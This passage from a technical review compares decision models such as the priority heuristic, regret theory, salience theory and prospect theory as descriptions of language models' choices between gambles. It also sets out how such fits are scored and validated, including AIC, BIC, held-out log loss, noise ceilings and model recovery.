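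2. Otherwise, compare the probabilities of the minimum gains. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, choose the option with the lower probability.
3. Otherwise, choose the option with the higher maximum gain.

In the first step, the chooser rounds the threshold to the nearest number in the series 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and so on, so a highest gain of 4,000 gives a threshold of 500 instead of 400. For losses, the chooser follows the same order but prefers the lower minimum loss, then the higher probability of that minimum loss, then the lower maximum loss. If an option has more than two outcomes, the third step also requires a difference of at least a tenth of the highest gain, and a fourth step compares the probabilities of the maximum gains.

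Nothing in these steps is fitted to data. Brandstätter and colleagues chose the order from earlier evidence and an experiment with 41 students, and they set the thresholds at a tenth because people count in tens. The steps do not cover gambles that mix gains with losses, and so do not predict the choices researchers use to estimate loss aversion.

The heuristic is also limited to difficult choices, so it does not apply when one option is plainly better or the expected values are very different. For example, it would pick an 86% chance of 19 over a 74% chance of 88, because the probabilities of getting nothing differ by 12 points, but most people choose the second gamble. In a set of 450 problems, the heuristic predicted majority choices better than its rivals when the expected values were similar, but worse when the larger expected value was more than about twice the smaller.

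In the choice between the gamble on 5,000 and the sure 3,500, the minimum gains are 0 and 3,500. They differ by more than the threshold of 500, so the heuristic predicts the sure amount at the first step, without using the probability of 0.80. In the loss version, the gamble has the lower minimum loss, so the heuristic predicts the gamble. Both predictions match those of prospect theory with the 1992 parameters.

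Lowering the sure amount to 2,500 makes the two models predict different choices. The minimum gains still differ by much more than 500, so the heuristic still predicts the sure amount. Under prospect theory, the gamble is worth about 2,840, so the theory now predicts the gamble. The expected values are 4,000 and 2,500, a ratio of 1.6, which is within the heuristic's range. Expected utility predicts the sure 2,500 only if its curve is extreme, with an exponent below about 0.32. If a language model usually took the sure 2,500, that would therefore be evidence for the heuristic that the original pair cannot provide.

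The heuristic also reproduces the Allais-type reversal. A 20% chance of 5,000 and a 25% chance of 3,500 have the same minimum gain, and the probabilities of getting nothing differ by only 5 points, so the heuristic predicts a choice of the gamble with the higher prize.

The priority heuristic can predict choices that go round in a circle. In 1969, Amos Tversky used five gambles that ran from a 29% chance of $5.00 to a 46% chance of $4.00. The probabilities of neighbouring gambles differ by 4 or 5 points, so the heuristic picks the higher prize each time. The probabilities of the first and last gambles differ by 17 points, so it picks the more likely prize. Tversky's participants mostly chose the same way, with 65% to 75% preferring the higher prize in each neighbouring pair and 63% preferring the more likely prize when comparing the first and last gambles. A model that gives each gamble one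 fixed value can produce such a circle only through noise.

### Regret theory

Someone who gambles on 5,000 and loses gets nothing and knows they could have had 3,500. According to regret theory, which the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden and the decision theorist David Bell proposed in 1982, people anticipate this regret and its opposite, rejoicing, when they choose. As in salience theory, people compare the options state by state, but regret theory adjusts the values of the payoffs rather than their probabilities.

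Ge and colleagues use a version with two parameters besides noise. If d is what an option pays minus what the alternative pays in the same state, its value in that state is:

Q(d) = d + κ × sign(d) × |d|^α

The option's score is the sum of these values, each multiplied by the probability of its state. The parameter κ sets how much regret and rejoicing matter, and an α above 1 makes large differences count disproportionately. The two options' scores then go into the logit rule. If κ is 0 or α is 1, the model makes the same predictions as expected value with a logit rule.

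With all payoffs divided by 5,000, the gamble pays 0.30 more than the sure 3,500 with probability 0.80 and 0.70 less with probability 0.20. Its expected advantage is 0.10. With an α of 2, the regret term is 0.80 × 0.09 − 0.20 × 0.49 = −0.026, so regret outweighs this advantage if κ is above about 3.8. If α is below about 1.64, no positive κ can produce a preference for the sure amount.

Against a sure 2,500, the differences are +0.50 and −0.50. They are the same size and the positive one is four times as likely, so regret theory always predicts a choice of the gamble.

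The same reasoning applies to every choice between a 50:50 gamble and a sure amount. The larger of the two differences determines the choice, so regret theory predicts that people always prefer the option with the higher expected value and split evenly when the expected values are equal. Bordalo and colleagues regard this as a weakness, since people tend to avoid fair 50:50 gambles over gains, as salience theory predicts. In experiments that use only 50:50 gambles, a chooser who follows regret theory would prefer the same options as one who maximises expected value, so only their choice frequencies could differ.

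With other probabilities, regret can produce much the same choices as probability weighting. When a gamble and a sure gain have the same expected value, any α above 1 favours the gamble if the chance of winning is below one half and the sure gain if it is above one half. These preferences reverse for losses, so regret produces the fourfold pattern without a weighting function.

| Model | 80% chance of 5,000 or a sure 3,500 | 80% chance of 5,000 or a sure 2,500 | 5% chance of 100 or a sure 5 |
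|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | gamble | gamble | even split |
| Expected utility, exponent 0.88 | gamble | gamble | sure amount |
| Cumulative prospect theory, 1992 medians | sure amount | gamble | gamble |
| Salience theory, δ = 0.7 | gamble | gamble | sure amount |
| Salience theory, δ = 0.5 | sure amount | gamble | sure amount |
| Priority heuristic | sure amount | sure amount | gamble |
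| Regret theory, α = 2, κ = 1 | gamble | gamble | gamble |
| Regret theory, α = 2, κ = 10 | sure amount | gamble | gamble |

Regret theory with a large κ makes the same three predictions as prospect theory. Researchers could separate the two by varying which payoffs occur in the same state, because regret theory, like salience theory, predicts that a payoff cancels out when both gambles give it in the same state.

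Most prompts that list two gambles do not say whether the same draw decides both. Bordalo and colleagues assume that people treat the gambles as separate draws, and they found that people made similar choices when told this explicitly. Anyone who fits salience or regret theory to a language model's choices has to make the same assumption or describe the draws in the prompt.

### The heuristic's record with people

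Brandstätter and colleagues tested the priority heuristic on 260 problems from four earlier studies, none of which had been designed for it. They counted a prediction as correct if it matched the majority's choice. For prospect theory, they used parameters from other studies and averaged the results.

| Problems | Priority heuristic | Cumulative prospect theory |
|---|---|---|
| 14 from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 study | 100% | 64% |
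| 90 with five-outcome gambles | 87% | 73% |
| 56 based on Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 study | 89% | 79% |
| 100 randomly drawn pairs | 85% | 82% |
| All 260 | 87% | 77% |

Borrowing parameters prevents prospect theory from gaining accuracy by fitting noise, but the result depends on which parameters researchers borrow. For the random pairs, prospect theory's accuracy was 89% with one set of parameters and 75% with another. When Brandstätter and colleagues used parameters fitted to the same problems, prospect theory matched 91% of the majority choices from the 1992 study and 99% of those for the random pairs. These figures overstate how well it would predict new choices, but they suggest that the borrowed parameters caused some of its errors.

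The heuristic also predicts that people take longer to choose when it requires more comparisons. In an experiment with 121 students, the median response time for two-outcome gambles was 9.3 seconds when the heuristic required one comparison and 10.1 seconds when it required three. For five-outcome gambles, the times were 10.3 and 11.8 seconds. These results support the idea that people compare gambles step by step, but there is no comparable measure for a language model that answers with a single letter.

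The psychologist Michael Birnbaum reported a choice pattern in 2004 that the priority heuristic cannot explain. One urn held 85 marbles worth $100 and 15 worth $50. The other held 95 marbles worth $100 and 5 worth $7. When Birnbaum split one prize in each urn across two colours of marble, 63% of people chose the second urn, but only 20% chose it when he listed each amount once. The heuristic picks the first urn both times because that urn's minimum prize is much higher. Cumulative prospect theory cannot explain the switch either, since the chances of each prize did not change.

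Brandstätter and colleagues replied that researchers can always construct problems that a given model fails to explain, so they had used large existing sets. But existing sets may contain few problems on which the models disagree. *An empirical test of the priority heuristic against cumulative prospect theory* (Glöckner and Betsch, 2008) used problems that could distinguish the two models. People's choices, decision times and information search all fitted prospect theory better. The heuristic predicted well on problems where it agreed with prospect theory, but badly on the others.

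### Giving a fixed rule an error rate

Counting majority choices ignores how large each majority was. A language model that takes the sure 3,500 in 11 of 20 answers counts the same as one that takes it in all 20. Scoring individual choices requires a predicted probability for each one. Salience theory and regret theory produce values that the logit rule can convert into probabilities, but the priority heuristic only predicts which option will be chosen.

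The usual remedy is to add an error rate, the probability that the chooser does the opposite of what the heuristic predicts. Suppose that 85 of a language model's 100 choices agree with the heuristic. The best-fitting error rate is then 0.15, and the heuristic with this error rate assigns a probability of 0.85 to the option it predicts in each choice. The error rate is one free parameter, as many as expected value has with a logit rule. At an error rate of 0.50, the heuristic predicts no better than a coin toss.

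A constant error rate makes errors equally likely in every choice, whereas the logit rule predicts more errors when the values are close. With a constant rate, the heuristic would predict that a sure 3,500 and a sure 2,500 are equally likely to be chosen over the gamble. Researchers could use a separate error rate for each step of the heuristic. This would add parameters, but the predictions for the two sure amounts would still be the same because the first step decides both choices.

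Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*, show how much noise matters. They fitted several models to 182 problems and predicted the share of people choosing each option in 48 new ones. They also fed each model's predictions and the problems' features into a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees.

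| Model | Mean squared error on its own | Error with a random forest |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 0.0100 | 0.0092 |
| Cumulative prospect theory with noise | 0.0198 | 0.0190 |
| Cumulative prospect theory without noise | 0.1406 | 0.0232 |
| Priority heuristic | 0.2378 | 0.0375 |

Adding noise to prospect theory reduced its error by a factor of seven, so the heuristic's poor score must partly, but not entirely, reflect its lack of an error rate. If 75% of people agreed on every problem, a strict rule that always predicted the majority choice would have an error of 0.0625. To reach the heuristic's error of 0.2378, a strict rule would have to predict the minority choice on about a third of the problems. The heuristic also did worse than prospect theory in the random forest, which could learn how much weight to give each prediction. Brandstätter and colleagues could fairly object to any problems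 whose gambles have very different expected values.

Plonsky and colleagues also estimated how many people a researcher would have to observe before their average choice predicted the next person's choice better than the model did. The number was about 15 for BEAST, 7 for prospect theory with noise, and less than one for the priority heuristic.

BEAST, short for "best estimate and sampling tools", combines sensitivity to expected value, a tendency to avoid options that are likely to bring regret, and four weaker tendencies. Regret in BEAST depends on how often an option turns out worse than the alternative, whereas in regret theory the size of the difference matters too. BEAST had an advantage because Plonsky and colleagues also trained it on choices with feedback and with unknown probabilities, though it was designed mainly for those choices, not the ones in this test.

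These results came from an open competition with 20 entries. The winner was a machine-learning model that used BEAST's predictions and psychological features as inputs, and a purely behavioural model based on BEAST came a close second. The only entry that used no behavioural theory finished 16th. Behavioural theory may help less when people read about gambles in words. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (Marantz and Plonsky, 2025) found that GPT-4o, fine-tuned on such choices, predicted people's choices better than models that combined machine learning with behavioural theory. The study used GPT-4o to predict people's choices rather than to make its own.

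### Tests on language models

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a fit of salience theory or the priority heuristic to a language model's choices between gambles. Marks and Vollberg compared five models in 2026, but did not include salience theory, the priority heuristic or regret theory. Ge and colleagues fitted regret theory to their language models, but not the other two.

Expected utility and cumulative prospect theory sometimes fail to predict language models' choices. Zhu and colleagues compared both theories' predictions with the preferences of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model from 2024, among three-outcome gambles, and neither theory captured the overall pattern. The prospect theory parameters came from research on people, so other values might have done better, but the researchers concluded that language models may need their own descriptive models.

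The priority heuristic would be easy to test on existing data because it has no parameters apart from an error rate, but not every data set would be informative. For two of Ge and colleagues' three pairs, the heuristic predicts the same choices as expected value, for both gains and losses. They differ only on the choice between the gamble on 5,000 and the sure 3,500, where the heuristic agrees with prospect theory.

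The nearest test of salience theory's central idea is a study of shopping choices, *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026). It examined a later theory by Shleifer and others, in which the context of a choice changes how much attention people pay to price and quality. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov gave 12 language models, including GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek v4 Pro, choices between a standard and a premium product. Some prompts suggested buying for pleasure, for example as a treat, and others suggested a practical purchase. On average, the models chose the premium product more than twice as often with the pleasure prompts as with the practical ones.

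The shift in attention mostly did not appear. In the ten language models where the researchers could measure it, the model became both less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality, as the theory predicts, in only 26% of the combinations of model and prompt type. In 12%, both changes went in the opposite direction. This counts against a human-like attention mechanism in these models, but Sun and colleagues varied the shopping context, not the contrast between payoffs, so salience theory's contrast function could still predict choices between gambles.

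Some evidence also suggests that the value a language model gives an option depends on the alternatives. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked 12 language models, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, to choose between investments described by their expected return and standard deviation. Adding a third investment that was plainly worse could change how strongly a language model preferred one of the original two over the other. If each option had a fixed value and choices followed a logit rule, the relative odds of choosing the original two would have stayed the same.

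This does not necessarily support salience theory or regret theory. Buchanan and Foster found that moving an option to a different position in the list could also change its value, so the extra investment may have mattered because it changed the layout. The language models' rankings of the investments stayed fairly stable, and their choices rarely formed a cycle, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A.

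## How rival models are scored

Each model in the last two sections, combined with an error rule, assigns a probability to every choice a language model could make. Researchers score the models by comparing these probabilities with the language model's actual choices. They can make this comparison in several ways, and which model scores best sometimes depends on the method they use.

### Measures of fit

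Most measures start from the negative log-likelihood, or misfit. To calculate it, researchers take the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each chosen option, reverse the sign and add up the results. A choice with a predicted probability of 0.90 adds 0.11, one with 0.50 adds 0.69 and one with 0.01 adds 4.61, so confident mistakes increase the misfit most. Researchers fit a model by searching for the parameter values that give the lowest misfit.

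Adding parameters to a model almost always improves its fit to the choices used for fitting. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, describe the extreme case of a model with one parameter per choice, each set to the option chosen. This model fits those choices perfectly but can't predict any others.

An invented example shows how the measures deal with this problem. Suppose a language model chooses ten times from each of 40 pairs of gambles, for a total of 400 choices. Expected value, whose only parameter is the inverse temperature, has a misfit of 210. A five-parameter version of prospect theory (one exponent, λ, two probability-weighting parameters and the inverse temperature) has a misfit of 203. A coin toss would have a misfit of 400 × ln 2, or about 277.

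| Measure | Formula | Expected value | Prospect theory | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misfit | sum of −ln(probability of the chosen option) | 210 | 203 | prospect theory |
| AIC | 2 × misfit + 2 × parameters | 422 | 416 | prospect theory |
| BIC | 2 × misfit + parameters × ln(choices) | 426 | 436 | expected value |
| Pseudo-R² | 1 − misfit / misfit of a coin toss | 0.24 | 0.27 | prospect theory |

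The Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) both add a penalty for each parameter to twice the model's misfit (its negative log-likelihood), and lower scores are better. The penalty per parameter is 2 for AIC and the natural logarithm of the number of choices, here 6.0, for BIC. Prospect theory has four more parameters than expected value, so it must lower the misfit by more than 4 to score better on AIC and by more than 12 to score better on BIC. It lowers the misfit by 7, so it scores better than expected value on AIC but worse on BIC.

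AIC estimates how well a fitted model would predict new answers of the same kind, while BIC approximates how strongly the data support one model over another. If both models seemed equally plausible beforehand, a BIC difference of 10 in favor of expected value would mean odds of about 150 to 1 for it.

Expected value is a special case of prospect theory, so prospect theory's misfit can't exceed expected value's. With 400 choices, the largest lead expected value could have is the difference in penalties, which is 24 points on BIC and 8 on AIC. Prospect theory's lead has no comparable limit. A 10-point lead on BIC is therefore fairly large for expected value but close to the bottom of the possible range for prospect theory.

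Pseudo-R² measures how well a model fits the choices, from 0 (no better than a coin toss) to 1 (perfect prediction). This simple form doesn't penalize extra parameters, so the model with more parameters nearly always scores higher.

Accuracy is the share of choices in which the model gave the chosen option a probability above one half. It is easy to understand but ignores how confident the predictions were. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig (2024) point out in *Stochastic heuristics for decisions under risk and uncertainty* that accuracy treats predictions of 0.49 and 0.51 as opposites. They imagine a chooser who takes option A 99% of the time in one pair and 51% of the time in another. A model that predicts exactly these frequencies has the same accuracy as one that swaps them, predicting 51% for the first pair and 99% for the second. With 100 answers to each pair, the first model has a misfit (negative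 log-likelihood) of 75 and the second a misfit of 294.

Held-out log loss is the average negative log of the probability a model gave to the option chosen, calculated on choices that the researcher kept out of the fitting. Lower scores are better, and a model that gives each of two options a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69. Models score well when their probabilities match the frequencies of unseen choices. The measure needs no separate penalty for extra parameters, because a parameter that only fitted chance variation makes these predictions worse. Deciding which choices to hold out is difficult.

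### Ten times as many answers, but no new gambles

Suppose the researcher sends each of the 40 prompts 100 times instead of ten and gets the same choice frequencies. Every misfit grows tenfold, but the BIC penalty per parameter rises only from 6.0 to 8.3. The table adds a third model, which is a list of the 40 observed frequencies. Its misfit in the original data is 180, an invented figure.

| Model | Parameters | BIC, 400 choices | BIC, 4,000 choices |
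|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 1 | 426 | 4,208 |
| Prospect theory | 5 | 436 | 4,101 |
| List of 40 frequencies | 40 | 600 | 3,932 |

With more answers to the same 40 pairs of gambles, BIC has gone from favouring expected value by 10 points to favouring prospect theory by 107. The extra answers measure the 40 frequencies precisely enough to show that prospect theory comes closer to them than expected value does. But they have also moved the model that just lists those frequencies from last place to first in the BIC ranking, even though it gives no prediction for a 41st pair.

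Any simple formula is slightly wrong about a real chooser. A language model might favour round numbers, for instance, or respond differently to a gamble that appeared in its training text. A flexible formula can fit more of these quirks than a simpler one, and with enough answers, the improvement in fit outweighs any fixed penalty for complexity.

A researcher can largely choose how many answers to collect from a language model, whereas each extra answer from a person takes time and money. Each repeat of a question gives another draw from the same underlying probability, which some services report directly. The researcher could multiply that probability by any number of imaginary answers and get almost any BIC.

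A comparison across gambles avoids this. In the example, prospect theory's advantage of 7 over 40 pairs averages 0.175 per pair. If the advantage had a standard deviation of 1.5 between pairs, the standard error of the average would be 1.5/√40, or 0.24, so the average would be less than one standard error from zero. With ten times as many answers and the same frequencies, the advantage and its standard error both grow tenfold, so the conclusion stays the same and only more pairs would make it firmer.

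Statisticians express the same idea as a design effect, the factor by which clustering reduces the effective sample size. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the formula as 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the average number of answers per question and ρ measures how alike answers to the same question are. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery in Google's Gemini models, collected 8,830 responses to 350 prompts. With a ρ of 0.171, the design effect was 5.15, so the responses carried about as much information as 1,716 independent ones.

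If answers to the 40 pairs were that similar, 400 answers would be equivalent to 158 independent ones for estimating an average, such as the overall share of risky choices. 4,000 answers would be equivalent to 223, and further repeats could never raise the figure above 234.

### What to hold out

The same distinction matters for held-out prediction. If a researcher splits the 400 answers at random, nearly every pair of gambles has answers in both the fitting data and the test data. The list of 40 frequencies would then predict well, because it was computed from other answers to the same prompts. A good score on this test shows that a model can reproduce the choice frequencies for gambles in the fitting data.

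To test whether a formula carries over to other amounts and probabilities, the researcher has to hold out all the answers to some pairs of gambles. The list of frequencies cannot predict choices in those pairs. Fudenberg and colleagues drew this distinction for strategic games in the 2019 version of their paper. They said random splits suited their question, whereas holding out whole games tests how well a model extrapolates from one game to another. Prospect theory's high score on people's valuations of gambles came from a random split.

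Differently worded prompts can present the same gamble. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of how harmful behaviour spreads in language models, counts a prompt, its paraphrases and every answer to any of them as one cluster. For gambles, a cluster should include both orders of the options and every rewording. It should probably also include copies with all payoffs multiplied by ten, since several of the models treat the two versions almost identically. Holding out a whole type of gamble, such as every pair that includes a probability below 0.10, is a harder test than holding out single clusters.

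### One system is not many subjects

Adding participants to a study of people shows how far a result applies to others, but sampling a language model again does not. For this reason, *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), which gave people and language models the same short descriptions to rate, grouped the human ratings by person and the model ratings by description. For each model, it drew 200 ratings of every description from one output distribution.

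*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) uses the term pseudoreplication for analysing single responses as if they came from independent participants. If a researcher averages 20 runs into one figure per language model, the sample size for any claim about language models in general is the number of models, which is usually small. According to *GYROval*, the standard correction for clustering needs about 50 clusters, and with 11 to 20 language models, a test with a nominal false positive rate of 5% has an actual rate of 8% to 12%. Language models from one company may also share training data and methods, which would make them even less independent.

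A researcher can study one system thoroughly. For example, testing GPT-5.2 on enough new gambles could show whether prospect theory predicts its choices better than expected value does. The result would apply to that system under the prompts and settings tested.

### Near-certain choices and the noise ceiling

Some language models choose the same option almost every time, which causes problems for likelihood-based fits. Suppose a language model makes 400 choices between pairs of options whose expected values differ by 0.10, and it always takes the option with the higher expected value. Raising the inverse temperature β from 100 to 1,000 then lowers the total misfit by only 0.02. The likelihood is nearly flat and has no peak, so the fitting software keeps raising β until it reaches the upper limit the researcher set.

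The other parameters are just as poorly determined. If a language model always takes an 80% chance of 5,000 over a sure 3,500, its choices are compatible with every exponent above about 0.63. Wilson and Collins say that an estimate at the edge of its permitted range is often a warning sign. In simulations of a learning task, they could recover β well only between about 1 and 10, because very large values produce almost identical behaviour.

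A single odd answer can then dominate the comparison. With a β of 60 and a gap of 0.50, one choice of the worse option adds 30 to the misfit, more than four times the total difference between the models in the 400-choice example. Researchers can limit this effect by including a lapse rate, a small probability that the answer is random. A lapse rate of 1% gives every option a probability of at least 0.005, so no single answer can add more than 5.3.

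When a language model's choices are noisy, even the best achievable score is well short of perfect. If the language model takes the gamble 70% of the time, no rival model can predict its individual answers to that pair with more than 70% accuracy in the long run, or with a log loss below 0.61. This limit is called the noise ceiling. Wang and colleagues score their models by accuracy on held-out pairs and, for this reason, warn readers not to expect figures close to 100%.

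A score is hard to interpret without the ceiling. Fudenberg and colleagues tested one model of human play on two sets of strategic games. The model achieved about two thirds of the possible improvement over guessing in each set, though its error rates alone, 49% in the first set and 44% in the second, suggest that it suited the second better. Guessing had an error rate of 66% in both sets, and the lowest achievable error rates were 41% in the first and 34% in the second.

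In the 400-choice example, prospect theory's misfit is 7 lower than expected value's. The largest possible reduction, estimated from the list of frequencies, is roughly 30. This estimate is somewhat too high because, with ten answers per pair, the list also fits chance variation. A researcher can correct for this by calculating the frequencies from half of the answers and scoring them on the other half.

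A model's misfit may also be low because the chooser is less noisy, even if the model describes the chooser poorly. Wilson and Collins simulated two kinds of learner and found that a model of the first kind predicted the second kind's choices better than the first kind's, because the second kind was less noisy. For the same reason, a lower log loss for prospect theory on one language model's choices than on another's doesn't show that the theory describes the first language model better.

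### How the error rule can decide the winner

The rule for errors can determine which model scores better. In *Choice Rules Can Affect the Informativeness of Model Comparisons*, Zilker (2022) paired expected utility and prospect theory with several error rules. The table shows the predicted probability of choosing the riskier option in two pairs, with an exponent of 0.88 in both theories and a γ of 0.61 in prospect theory.

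| Pair | Error rule | Expected utility | Prospect theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of $4 or a sure $3 | constant 10% error | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 80% chance of $4 or a sure $3 | logit, β = 5 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 20% chance of $4 or 25% chance of $3 | constant 10% error | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 20% chance of $4 or 25% chance of $3 | logit, β = 5 | 0.53 | 0.64 |

In the second pair, both theories assign the riskier gamble a higher value. With a constant error rate, their predictions are identical, so no amount of data from this pair could distinguish them. Their predictions differ under the logit rule because the gap in value between the gambles is wider under prospect theory.

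Zilker then simulated 100 answers to each pair in sets of 100 pairs like the second one, and compared the theories using Bayes factors, which measure how much more probable the data are under one model than under another. When the comparison assumed logit errors, it strongly favoured expected utility if the choices came from expected utility with logit errors, but favoured prospect theory if they came from expected utility with a constant error rate or no errors. The logarithm of the Bayes factor was about −35 in both of the latter cases, where anything below −4.6 counts as extreme evidence.

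The simulated chooser in those cases did not use probability weighting. It chose more consistently between gambles of similar value than the logit rule allows, and prospect theory's extra parameter could partly compensate for this. A language model that gives almost the same answer every time may well resemble this chooser, so if prospect theory wins by a large margin under the logit rule, the result needs checking with another error rule. The choice of gambles also matters. When Zilker drew pairs at random, so that the theories sometimes favoured different options, comparisons that assumed a constant error rate became more informative.

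Random variation in a chooser's preferences can also create false evidence of probability weighting. Bhatia and Loomes (2017), in *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice*, simulated a chooser with a linear value function whose weighting parameter γ varied between 0.5 and 1.5 from one choice to the next, with an average of 1 (no distortion). With logit errors added, this chooser usually preferred a sure $8 to an 80% chance of $10, but a 20% chance of $10 to a 25% chance of $8, which is an Allais-type reversal. When they fitted a constant γ to similar simulated choices, the estimate was below 1, as if the chooser overweighted small probabilities.

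Pooling answers across different wordings or assigned personalities could create the same kind of variation if the language model's attitude to risk shifts with the prompt. Fitting the answers to each prompt separately would show whether it does.

If a language model tends to choose the first option, pooling choices from both orders makes that tendency look like noise. When Wilson and Collins simulated learners with a bias towards one side, adding a parameter for the bias made the estimates of the other parameters much more accurate. The equivalent for gambles is a constant in the logit rule that favours the first option.

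Heuristics are at a disadvantage because they usually have only a constant error rate. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig suggest fixing this for maximin, the rule of taking the option with the better minimum payoff, by putting the difference between the two minimums into the logit rule. The first step of the priority heuristic could work the same way, and would then predict that a language model takes a sure 3,500 over an 80% chance of 5,000 more reliably than it takes a sure 2,500 over the same gamble.

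### Model recovery

Before trusting a comparison, researchers can check whether it identifies the correct model in simulated data, a procedure called model recovery. They use one candidate model to simulate choices on the same gambles, and with the same number of answers, as in the real study. They then fit every candidate to the simulated choices and note which one scores best. They repeat this many times for each candidate and count how often the model that generated the choices comes first.

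Spiliopoulos and Hertwig ran 10,000 model-recovery simulations with 50 random pairs of gambles, payoffs from 0 to 100 and eight candidate models. They added random errors to the payoffs to make the simulated choices noisy, then picked the candidate with the highest accuracy. If the model that generated the choices tied for the highest accuracy, they counted it as recovered.

| Standard deviation of the errors | Expected value recovered when true | Maximin recovered when true | Priority heuristic picked when maximin is true |
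|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97% | 86% | 26% |
| 20 | 70% | 50% | 38% |
| 50 | 41% | 28% | 28% |
| 100 | 26% | 22% | 24% |

With moderate noise, scoring by accuracy identified maximin only half the time. The most common mistake was picking the priority heuristic, which also starts by comparing minimum payoffs. At the highest noise level, the results were little better than picking one of the eight models at random. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig attribute this to candidate models that don't account for errors, and they recommend giving every model an error rule and scoring the probabilities it predicts.

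Researchers with real data know which model won and want to know which one produced the choices, so they also need to read the table from the winning model back to the true one. In an example by Wilson and Collins with five learning models and BIC, the simplest model won every time it was true. But it also won often when other models were true, so if it won, the chance that it had generated the data was only 54%. The most complex model won just 30% of the time when it was true, but if it won, the chance that it had generated the data was 97%.

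The same pattern could easily arise with gambles. If the choices are few and noisy, BIC will often pick expected value even when the chooser weights probabilities. A win for expected value is therefore weak evidence until a recovery test shows that prospect theory could have won. The simulated choices should be as noisy as the real ones, since models that are easy to distinguish at one noise level may be impossible to distinguish at another.

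Recovery can also help researchers choose a criterion. *The Consistency of Prior Movements Shapes Locomotor Use-Dependent Learning*, a study of how people adapt their walking, simulated its two models 1,000 times in each condition and found that AIC distinguished them better than BIC did.

Even a perfect recovery table covers only the models in it, so Wilson and Collins recommend simulating choices from the winning model and checking that they show the main patterns in the real choices. For instance, if a language model reverses its preference when both probabilities shrink, the simulated choices should show the same reversal.

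### Gambles that separate the models

A good set of gambles contains many pairs on which the candidates disagree. For a language model that hardly varies its answers, a useful design offers one gamble against a rising series of sure amounts and looks for the point where the choice switches. For an 80% chance of 5,000, the models predict these switch points:

| Model | Sure amount at which the choice switches |
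|---|---|
| Expected value | 4,000 |
| Expected utility, exponent 0.88 | 3,880 |
| Salience theory, δ = 0.7 | 3,680 |
| Regret theory, α = 2, κ = 10 | 3,410 |
| Cumulative prospect theory, 1992 medians | 2,840 |
| Priority heuristic | sure amount throughout, from 2,500 to 4,500 |

One switch point can't distinguish the models, because adjusting a free parameter can make another model switch at the same point. Expected utility with an exponent of 0.39 switches at about 2,840, as prospect theory does, but it values a 20% chance of 5,000 at only about 84, compared with 1,090 under prospect theory. Unequal probabilities, from a few percent to nearly 100%, are therefore the most important part of a test of probability weighting.

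Some of the gambles should have two payoffs above zero. When every gamble pays either one amount or nothing, the better option under prospect theory depends only on the payoffs and on w(p) raised to the power 1/a, where a is the value function's exponent. A change in the weighting function can then exactly offset a change in the value function's curvature, leaving all preferences the same. Any estimate that separates the two relies on the assumed shape of the weighting function or on the error rule.

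Common-ratio pairs of gambles, such as Zilker's two, test for an Allais-type reversal by dividing both probabilities in one pair by the same number to make the other. The effect in people can be modest. *Generated outcomes in risky choice reveal biased sampling and sequential dependencies* reports that people chose an 80% chance of £4 over a sure £3 in 44% of cases, and a 20% chance of £4 over a 25% chance of £3 in 58%. If a language model chose at these rates, a researcher would need about 270 answers to the first pair and 140 to the second to put each rate two standard errors from one half. Repeated answers are worth collecting here because the test depends on the exact frequencies in two particular pairs.

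Any test of loss aversion needs mixed gambles, which can end in either a gain or a loss. They work best alongside gains-only and losses-only gambles, which allow the curvature of the value function to be estimated separately. In some of the mixed pairs, both options should be risky, because if the alternative is always to refuse the gamble and get nothing, a general tendency to refuse looks the same as loss aversion.

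Changing the payoffs tests other parts of the models. Multiplying every payoff by 100 leaves the preferred option unchanged under expected value, expected utility with a power function and prospect theory, but a logit rule that doesn't rescale the amounts predicts far more consistent choices. Adding the same amount to every payoff changes the contrasts between payoffs in salience theory. It can also turn losses into gains, which prospect theory values differently.

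A comparison should report results separately for ties, the pairs whose options have equal expected value. The expected-value model gives each option in a tie a probability of 0.50, whatever its inverse temperature. Suppose a set includes 100 ties and the language model takes the sure option in 90 of them. The expected-value model has a misfit of 69.3 on these choices, while a rival that gives the sure option a probability of 0.90 has a misfit of 32.5. That gap of 36.8 could decide the comparison, even though it reflects a single preference that one extra parameter can describe.

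A language model might also calculate expected values correctly and choose the sure option only when they are tied. If it switches to the gamble as soon as the gamble is worth 1% more, it is breaking ties, whereas a curved utility function would usually require a larger premium. Reporting ties in a separate row shows readers whether prospect theory still predicts choices better than expected value does when the options' expected values differ.

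## Comparisons by penalised fit on choices between a gamble and a sure amount

Two studies from 2026 fitted expected value and versions of prospect theory to the same language model choices and compared them by BIC. Both studies offered only 50:50 gambles against a sure amount, so neither tests probability weighting. Prospect theory usually had the lower BIC, but neither study tested a model that combines expected value with a constant tendency to take or avoid gambles. The published figures suggest that such a model would sometimes have had the lowest BIC.

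### Nine language models and five value models

Marks and Vollberg gave each simulated participant three kinds of choice, 30 of each. In the mixed choices, the gamble could win or lose money and the alternative was a guaranteed £0. In the gain-only choices, the gamble paid a prize or nothing and the alternative was a smaller sure gain. The loss-only choices had the same structure, with losses in place of gains. About half of the sure gains and losses were within 20% of the gamble's expected value, so even weak preferences could affect the results. Marks and Vollberg instructed the language model to select the option it would prefer, without mentioning expected value or total winnings.

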